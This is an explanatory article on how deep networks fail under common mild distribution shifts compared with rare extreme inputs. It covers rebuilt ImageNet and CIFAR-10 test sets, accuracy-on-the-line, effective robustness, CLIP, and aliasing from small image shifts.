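# How deep networks fail under mild and common distribution shifts, compared with rare extreme inputs

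## Frequency, size and harm: what the comparison involves

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It occurs with nearly every deployed model. The photographs may come from a newer camera, or the patients from another hospital, and occasionally an input resembles nothing in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether the danger lies in small, common shifts or in large, rare ones. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing four quantities: how often a kind of input occurs, how far it lies from the training data, how often the model gets it wrong, and how much harm each error does.

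### Training, testing and shift

A deep network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers train it on examples labelled with the right answers, rather than writing rules for telling dogs from cats. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often many millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The network's test accuracy is the share it gets right of the labelled examples that developers kept out of training.

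The held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. Researchers call such data in-distribution, and data from a different source out-of-distribution. Test accuracy is good evidence only of how a model will perform on in-distribution data. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were harder to find than sick patients, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking. A test set drawn from the same samples would have given the same near-perfect score. Correlations between such differences and the label are called spurious because they hold in the training data but not in use.

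Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found half a dozen names in use for dataset shift and proposed one definition. Shift is present whenever P(x, y), how often an input x occurs with the right answer y, differs between training and use. There are three standard kinds of shift.

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same: P(x) differs and P(y|x) does not. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night.
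- **Label shift.** The mix of answers changes, but each answer still comes with the same sort of input: P(y) differs and P(x|y) does not. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay as they were.
- **Concept shift.** The inputs stay the same and the right answer changes: P(y|x) differs and P(x) does not. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same can depends on where it is.

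Real shifts are rarely of just one kind. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set simultaneous changes aside because they considered them rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. But Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat mixtures as the normal case. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when training and use cover different ranges of inputs. If the training data contain nothing like a given input, they contain no relation between that input and an answer, so there is nothing to compare the new relation with.

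### Mild, common and extreme

A mild shift is a small departure from the training data. A common shift occurs often in use, whatever its size. An extreme input is rare in use and far from the training data. Size and frequency are separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

A customer who writes "end my plan" where most write "cancel my subscription" is an example of a small, frequent shift (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). Nightfall is a large, frequent shift for a camera system trained on daytime images. A stop sign that a traffic officer holds upside down, and that drivers should therefore disregard, is a large, rare shift, and is among the oddities a self-driving car must handle (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*).

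Adversarial examples, which are among the most heavily studied objects in the field, are both small and rare. They are inputs that someone has altered by deliberate search so that the network errs, often too slightly for people to notice, and they hardly ever turn up outside an attack. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compares the attacker to a car enthusiast who drains the brake fluid. This is easy to do, but nobody calls cars brittle because of it. Lohn adds that natural conditions such as snow do not adapt to confuse a classifier. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers are likely to waste resources on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or that users would almost never meet, and propose searching for those with a fair chance of occurring.

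The size of a shift also depends on whether a network or a person judges it. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) took three large collections of web images, each meant to be broad, and trained a network on a million images from each to name the collection an image came from. On new images it was right 84.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task, with no time limit and free access to the training images, and averaged 45.4%. Invisible traces of file compression cannot be the main explanation for the network's accuracy, because it still reached 68.4% on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. When Liu and He instead drew three sets at random from a single collection, so that there was no difference to find, accuracy on new images fell to chance.

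Liu and He also trained a network on each of six collections, using a task that needs no labels, and tested every network on all six. On each collection, the network that had trained on it had the lowest error. So a network may be able to detect a difference that people barely can, and that difference may also raise its error. Anyone who calls a shift mild therefore has to say which measure they are using. Statisticians have several measures of the distance between two sets of data, though Lohn suspects that certifiers may have to settle for rough grades from "near" to "very far".

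### Counting failures and harm

Software engineers describe how people use a program by its operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in actual operation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply the idea to deep networks. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two things for each cell: how often inputs will fall in it, and how often the network errs there. Multiplying the two and adding up over all cells gives the overall failure rate. With pᵢ for the frequency of inputs of kind i and eᵢ for the failure rate on them:

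failures per input = Σ pᵢ × eᵢ

The failure share of one kind of input is the part of this sum that comes from it. Ordinary test accuracy is calculated the same way, but with the test set's frequencies instead of those in actual use. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers tend to collect similar amounts of data for each category, although the categories are not equally common in practice.

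Failures also differ in what they cost. Zhao and colleagues mention a classifier of traffic lights, for which reading red as green is dangerous and other mistakes merely hurt performance. Writing hᵢ for the harm done by each failure gives:

harm per input = Σ pᵢ × eᵢ × hᵢ

Each kind's harm share is its part of this second sum. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar method to score the safety of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the violation, a formula they take from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 work on risk.

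To see how much the two shares can differ, suppose a network receives a million inputs, and each failure on an extreme input does 1,000 times as much harm as a failure on any other input.

| Kind of input (invented figures) | Number | Failure rate | Failures | Failure share | Harm units | Harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 64.0% | 9,000 | 12% |
| Mildly shifted | 99,900 | 5% | 4,995 | 35.5% | 4,995 | 7% |
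| Extreme | 100 | 60% | 60 | 0.4% | 60,000 | 81% |

The network has by far its highest failure rate on the extreme inputs, but they account for only 60 of its 14,055 failures. Preventing those 60 would remove about 0.4% of the harm if all failures were equally bad, but 81% with the thousandfold weighting. The network has its lowest failure rate on routine inputs, yet they produce more failures than the mild shifts do because there are so many of them.

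The 81% depends heavily on how much worse an extreme failure is than an ordinary one, and just as heavily on how common extreme inputs are. Extreme failures account for half of all harm when each is about 233 times as bad as an ordinary one. If the factor stays at 1,000 but ten inputs in a million are extreme instead of a hundred, with mild shifts making up the difference, the extreme inputs' share of harm falls to 30%. If a thousand are extreme, it rises to 98%. At the original frequency, a test set of 10,000 images would contain one extreme input on average, which gives some idea of how hard rare events are to measure.

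Car makers already trade frequency against severity this way. Under ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, engineers grade a hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how probable exposure is and how easily someone could still avert the harm. Together, the three grades determine the safety requirement, which ranges from none through A to D, the strictest. In the table Lohn reproduces, a very improbable hazard that is life-threatening and that nobody can control gets an A. So does a highly probable hazard that threatens light or moderate injuries and that a driver can normally control.

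### Failures under a shift and failures it causes

In the invented example, the network fails on 4,995 mildly shifted inputs. At the routine failure rate of 1%, 999 failures would have happened without any shift, so the shift caused the other 3,996.

That subtraction assumes that the shifted inputs are otherwise no harder than the routine ones. An experimenter can ensure this by altering a set of images and scoring the network on both versions. Field data lack such pairs, so it is harder to tell how much of the error the shift caused. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Its error rate in Maryland is 39%, but the change of state accounts for only nine of those percentage points.

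To divide up a drop of this kind, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to guess, from a person's characteristics, which state the person comes from. The people it cannot place with confidence form a shared population, typical of both states, and the comparison then runs in three steps:

1. The researchers compare the model's error on West Virginians in general with its error on the shared population, using West Virginia's outcomes both times. An increase means that Maryland has more of the people the model already found hard.
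2. They stay with the shared population and switch to Maryland's outcomes. An increase here means that the relation between characteristics and employment has changed.
3. They move from the shared population to all of Maryland. This picks up errors on people of a sort that West Virginia rarely or never supplied.

The three amounts add up to the whole drop, and each has its own remedy. For the first, the developer can reweight the old data. The second may call for new labels or more facts about each person, and the third for data on the missing groups. Only the third involves unfamiliar inputs. A model can also do badly in a new place because familiar difficulties are more common there, and comparing accuracies alone cannot distinguish this cause from unfamiliar inputs.

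### The case for worrying about ordinary inputs

People call a system brittle when it works well within its design bounds and fails as soon as it leaves them. Lohn doubts that deep networks do either.

Lohn thinks the first half fails because the networks are not accurate enough even on the kind of data they were trained on. In 2020 the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, put the right label first for 80% to 90% of the images. Even with five guesses, they missed more than one image in a hundred. For equipment that acts only on demand, that accuracy meets at most the lowest grades of IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard. It falls far short for equipment that runs continuously. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach aviation's most lenient level, which is one failure in a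 thousand hours, while the strictest level is one in a billion hours.

Lohn took a thousand ImageNet pictures, degraded them in ten ways at ten strengths each, and ran five existing networks on the results without retraining them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, although the pattern varied with the network and the kind of damage. Published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, look similar. Its word error rate rose from 5.2% on clean readings to 21.6% on noisy recordings, while human transcribers went from 5.8% to 11.8%. Lohn considers the two declines comparable, and neither was a collapse, but the network's error rate roughly quadrupled while the humans' roughly doubled.

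This argument is strong when put into the formula. If the failure rate climbs slowly with distance from the training data while the number of inputs falls off quickly, most failures must lie close to the training data. The argument is weaker when it moves from a component to a system. Lohn acknowledges that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, through backups or a human who can take over, provided that the parts fail independently. A common shift such as dusk can undermine that condition because it affects every camera at once.

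The ImageNet scores are old, but recent work on much stronger models points the same way. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models questions that people find easy. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When success required sixteen correct answers out of sixteen, with four tries at each of four close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Independent errors on 3% of tries would have lowered it to about 61%, so the errors cluster on particular questions. The exam included only questions that some model had already failed, so these are not everyday failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

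### The case for worrying about rare surprises

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on harm. They write that rare events in the "long tail" are "extremely impactful", and they want researchers building tests to favour "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones. Their leading example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to an oddity in the market, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Counting ordinary trading errors would not have predicted a loss of that size. Their stop-sign examples include an upside-down sign in an officer's hand, which belongs in the tail, but also tilted and half-hidden signs, which are common.

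Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a call for "antifragile" AI that improves under stress, go further and argue that such surprises are inevitable. They borrow the term "black swan" for a catastrophe that a system's model of the world leaves out, or to which it gives almost no probability or too little cost. Their argument compares the real environment with the environment as an agent or its developers imagine it. Let π* be the plan that is really best and π† the plan that looks best in the imagined version. The gap between them is

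Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

where V is a plan's value in the real environment, and a black swan is a case where Δ is large. In a world with only two states, or only one step, no gap can open. With three or more states and two or more steps, it is possible to construct misjudgements of probability and cost under which the plan that looks best is catastrophically bad. Jin and Lee adapt these theorems from earlier work, and *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) puts forward a related claim: misjudgement alone can produce a black swan in an environment that never changes. Some disasters, in other words, need no distribution shift at all.

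The theorem shows that ruinous misjudgements can exist. The claim that they are "inevitable" rests on observations about people, chiefly that they disagree about extreme risks and that new attacks on AI systems keep surprising them. Rarity also still matters, because the bound that Jin and Lee cite for how badly a plan can be misvalued scales with the probability of the rare state times the degree of distortion. A less likely disaster therefore counts for less unless the misjudgement is correspondingly worse.

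The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical insurer that fixes the causes of fires as claims come in. First the yearly $5 million fires disappear, then the $25 million fires that came once a decade, until 95% of all fires are gone. The company's expected profit is still negative infinity, because the rare, enormous fires always determined it, and the company has now lost most of the smaller fires that might have served as warnings. The infinity depends on an assumption about how fast losses grow as fires become rarer, and real losses may be finite. Still, severity seems very uneven in at least some AI systems. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves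 well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

Both positions can be true of the same network, as in the invented example, where the first describes the failures and the second describes the harm. They still differ on causes. In the insurer's story, large fires are assumed to start from different problems than small ones, so fixing the causes of small fires would not prevent large ones. Lohn's gradual declines suggest that, for some kinds of damage, a severe failure is a more extreme form of a mild one, in which case repairing the common failures would reduce the rare ones too. Jin and Lee allow for some overlap, accepting in a footnote that the methods they recommend for black swans also deal with smaller, more routine shifts.

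## Test sets rebuilt to match the original

Researchers can study a very mild shift by rebuilding an old test set with new images, following the original procedure as closely as they can, and checking whether models score as well as before. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used image recognition datasets. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

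### The recipe and the drops

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, frogs and ships. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords, and paid students to pick out suitable ones. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword, because the mix of keywords affects what kinds of pictures a class contains. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". They collected new pictures from the 25 most common keywords in each class, in the same proportions as the original. One of them chose about 9,000 candidates using the instructions the students had been given, and another checked the choices, as the original researchers had. After removing near-copies of old pictures, they had a test set of 2,000, known as CIFAR-10.1.

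To rebuild the test set of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and clicked those that belonged to a named class. The share of workers who click a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained old ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could match the selection frequencies of the new set to those of the old. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

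Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test set | Model | Original | Rebuilt | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
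| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

### Candidate causes

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts. Let A(S) be a model's accuracy on the old test pictures and A(S′) its accuracy on the new ones. Let A(D) and A(D′) be the accuracies it would have on an endless supply of pictures from the old and the new process. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

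The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, the second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is chance in drawing the new pictures. Chance has little effect, since with 10,000 pictures the probability that it moves a score by more than two points is below 1 in 10,000.

The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test sets as on the old ones, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. The conventional suspicion was overfitting, because researchers had spent about a decade adjusting their models to score well on the same test pictures. If so, the newest models, which had been adjusted the most, should have lost the most accuracy. The results rule out the worst kind of overfitting, but not a kind that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

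Several other possible causes explained little of the drop. About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test pictures closely resembled training pictures, but that accounts for only 0.6 of the 8 or 9 percentage points a typical network lost. Readjusting a network's training settings for the new set raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new pictures to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.4% at best.

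The way people chose the pictures mattered far more. Recht and colleagues assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed wrong labels from all of them. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the pictures that workers had selected most often. It was 3.2 points lower for pictures selected by at least 70% of the workers who saw them, and 11.8 points lower for the matched set, ImageNetV2. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the accuracy range across nearly all the convolutional networks they tested, which were the standard type for images at the time.

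It was still unclear why the matched set was harder. Its average selection frequency was 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 of the original pictures, so by that measure it should have been no more difficult.

### Noise in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. In their analogy, one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that match the rigged ones. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and be kept, but on the next ten flips they will land tails about half the time.

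A selection frequency based on ten workers is noisy, like a short run of coin flips. A picture that 60% of all workers would click may happen to get eight clicks out of ten. Such luck is more common among the new pictures, because the Flickr pool contained many doubtful ones, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. New pictures are therefore less clear on average than old pictures with the same measured frequency.

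In a simplified model of the process, Engstrom and colleagues assume that true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The frequencies in the pool follow Beta(α, β) and those in the original test set follow Beta(α + 1, β). If n workers judge each picture, the rebuilt set is a mixture:

rebuilt = n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × unfiltered pool

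With α = β = 2, 29% of the rebuilt set looks like the unfiltered pool when there are ten workers, and 9% does when there are 40. This share approaches zero as the number of workers grows.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set was less clear after all. They also reran the matching on the original data with five workers' judgments per picture instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected from the explanation. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and an explicit model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

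About eight of the twelve points therefore come from a larger share of less clear pictures. In the terms of Cai and colleagues, cases on which the models already did poorly had become more common. The networks did make those extra errors, because of a shift that the researchers had tried to prevent but failed to notice. The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences in selection or from some overfitting. The correction also weakens the case against overfitting, because after it, each point gained on the old test corresponds to 1.01 points on the new one, with an uncertainty of 0.09.

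### How people scored

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the ImageNetV2 pictures were harder for people than the originals. Five of the researchers spent weeks learning the 1,000 classes, then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set, shuffled together. Many photographs show several things, such as a desk, a laptop and a mug, so any correct label counted. Four of the five scored between 0.7 and 0.9 points lower on ImageNetV2, and the fifth scored 0.5 points higher. On the same pictures, the widely used ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points and the best network lost 5.9.

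Five researchers are a small and unusual sample, and three had reviewed the pictures' labels before, though they then stayed away from the data for six months. The two who had never seen the pictures showed the same pattern. In a smaller test by Recht and colleagues, nine graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for models, and their accuracy averaged 0.8 points higher on the new pictures than on the original ones.

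These scores seem to conflict with the lower selection frequencies, but people can probably label the less clear pictures correctly if they take care. Shankar and colleagues' labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture and had a guide to the classes, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers skimmed grids of 48 pictures.

The shift was mild by the standard of trained people. It was also hard for networks to detect, at least on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test pictures from new ones, and the best network was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the networks were trained on only 3,200 pictures, far fewer than Liu and He had.

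### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its old one, the points fell close to a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Neither line can hold everywhere. A model with 15% accuracy on ImageNet would have to score below zero on ImageNetV2. The fit improves with the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share a of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The fitted line is then

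Φ⁻¹(new) = u × Φ⁻¹(old) + v

The best CIFAR-10 network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, far less than the random-features model's 12.5, but on the probit scale both lost about 0.45. Because the network started with so few failures, its small drop in accuracy was a large relative increase in failures. Its failure rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

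Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that would produce such a line. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulties follow a bell curve, and the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. They offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

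Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when all points lie on the line. R² was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

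### Effective robustness

If accuracy under shift mostly follows ordinary accuracy, a method that raises both may have done nothing special about the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy under shift, and β gives the accuracy under shift that ordinary models with the same acc₁ achieve. If β is the ImageNet line above, a network that scores 80% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2, and if it does, its effective robustness is zero. A second network that scores 75% on ImageNet and 65% on ImageNetV2, compared with the predicted 63.05%, has an effective robustness of about 2 points, although it is less accurate than the first on both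 sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also require relative robustness, meaning that a model must be more accurate under shift with a technique than without it.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, which served as the baseline, and 86 designed or trained to be robust. Some conditions used artificial changes such as noise, blur and adversarial attacks. Others used unmodified photographs and video frames, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

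Many of the robust models did well on artificial changes, but those results were only weakly related to their robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models outside the ordinary group, the correlation between accuracy on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For accuracy under adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. There are exceptions, such as training on artificially distorted pictures, which gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. But averaging scores over many artificial changes is a poor substitute for testing on new photographs.

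Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One network trained on 300 million pictures dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same collection showed no improvement. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, the amount of data made no difference to effective robustness.

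Their results show that models stronger than ResNet-50 improved much faster on the extreme inputs of ImageNet-A than on the mild shift of ImageNetV2. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. For these stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A but about one on ImageNetV2, so the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy hardly narrowed.

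### Why models line up, and when they do not

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend to the similarity of the models. A more accurate network usually classifies correctly almost every image that a less accurate one does. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, the chance that the less accurate model was right about an image and the more accurate one wrong was below 9%, and for most pairs it was below 5%.

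Suppose three models are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate, and each gets right everything the weaker ones do. The pictures then fall into four groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the two stronger ones get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that all three get wrong. A new test set can change the accuracies only by changing the sizes of these groups. If the sizes change moderately, the three models must stay near a line on a plot of new accuracy against original accuracy.

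Mania and Sra show that both conditions are necessary. If the new set has groups of 50%, 40%, 0% and 10%, the three models score 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model lies 20 points off the line. If the models instead make their errors independently, a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can put the middle model 16 points off the line, compared with at most 5.5 points when the errors are nested.

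The nested errors also make a second ImageNet network a poor backup for the first. The two tend to fail on the same pictures, whereas Lohn's backups have to fail independently.

Miller and colleagues found shifts where the linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift breaks down. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, ordinary accuracy was a much weaker guide to accuracy under shift. In wildlife photographs from new camera locations, R² was 0.88 for networks first trained on ImageNet but 0.54 for those trained from scratch. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, networks with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. How well ordinary test accuracy predicts performance therefore depends on the shift, and can't be determined from that accuracy alone.

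### Training on the web

Larger gains came from models that had not trained on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. Given a list of class names, CLIP picks the one that best fits a picture, without having seen labelled examples of the task. The paper reports that CLIP models used this way shrank the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven natural shifts by up to 75%.

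Much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and clearly rose only on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Fitting the classifier to ImageNet mostly helped only with pictures collected in the same way.

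Later work tried to identify which part of CLIP's training made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of pictures, the captions and the training objective as the main cause, and attributes the gains to where the pictures came from. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) questions whether captions matter so little. CLIP might also have done well because it was trained on pictures much like the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training pictures that were closer to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures were. The retrained models kept most of their advantage, so the similar pictures cannot fully explain it.

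Despite its broad training data, CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a basic statistical method applied to the raw pixels. Handwritten digits are easy and familiar to people, but CLIP did poorly on them because its training data contained almost no similar pictures.

The size of the gap on ImageNetV2 is uncertain for today's models, because the figures above come from models released by 2021. Researchers still use the set to test natural shift, as in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), but *LAION-C* (2025) describes the generalization of models trained on web-scale data as underexplored. Label errors also become a larger problem as scores rise. *When does dough become a bagel?* examines models that scored above 97% on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were valid answers, while about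 40% were plainly wrong. A remaining gap of a point or two would be hard to measure without rechecking the labels.

The rebuilt test sets show that an unintended shift can lower the accuracy of every model tested. We can use them to measure how often models fail under that shift, but not how often the shift occurs in practice, because Recht and colleagues built the sets themselves rather than sampling the inputs that deployed systems receive.

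## Small changes of position, viewpoint and lighting

Two photographs of the same object almost always differ at least slightly in the object's position, the viewing angle or the lighting. These differences are among the most common shifts a vision system encounters, and people often do not notice them. They are also easier to study than the shift to a rebuilt test set, because an experimenter can compare a network's predictions for the same picture before and after a small change.

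### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, altered each by one pixel, and counted how often a network's first choice of label changed. They tested six convolutional networks and made the alteration in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the picture, resized it to the 224 by 224 pixels that most of the networks expect, then moved the square by one pixel and cut again.
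- They shrank the picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same, but filled the background with colours blended from the picture's edges.
- They left the shrunken picture in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every picture, rather than searching for a shift that would do damage. People could not see the difference between the two versions, but with the shrunken pictures the label changed up to about 30% of the time. Among the five networks with exact figures, the rate was 11% to 29% on the black background and 5% to 14% with the cropped squares.

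However, shrinking a picture and surrounding it with black is itself a shift, because the networks had not trained on such images. The high rates may therefore come more from the border and the size than from the one-pixel move. Size clearly matters, since the label changed about 10% of the time when the embedded picture was close to full size and about 30% of the time at 100 pixels. Azulay and Weiss reply that if position made no difference to a network, it would give the same answer to any picture and its shifted copy, whatever the size. That is a fair test of the network's design, but the cropped squares are a better guide to ordinary use. In those, a change too small to see still altered between one label in twenty and one in seven.

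### How subsampling causes the changes

These results were surprising because convolutional networks are supposed to be insensitive to position. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A convolutional layer slides a small pattern detector over the image and records how strongly each position matches. If the image moves one pixel, the record moves one pixel too.
2. At the end, many networks average each detector's responses over all positions. The average does not depend on where the responses were, so the answer should stay the same.

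Most networks save computation by subsampling, which means keeping responses at only some positions, such as every second one. Whether a response is kept can therefore depend on where it falls.

Suppose a detector responds at one position out of seven, giving the signal 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. If the network keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, it gets 0 0 0 0 and loses the feature. If the image moves one step to the left, the signal becomes 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, and the same four positions give 0 1 0 0, which preserves the feature. This is called aliasing, and it happens when the sampling is too coarse for the detail in the signal.

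The standard remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it, so that each response spreads to its neighbours. Richard Zhang adapted this idea to modern networks in 2019. Azulay and Weiss show what it can and cannot do with a blur that spreads each response in the proportions 1, 4, 6, 4, 1:

| Step | Response at position 4 | Total | Response at position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
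| Sampled without blur | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Blurred, then sampled | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

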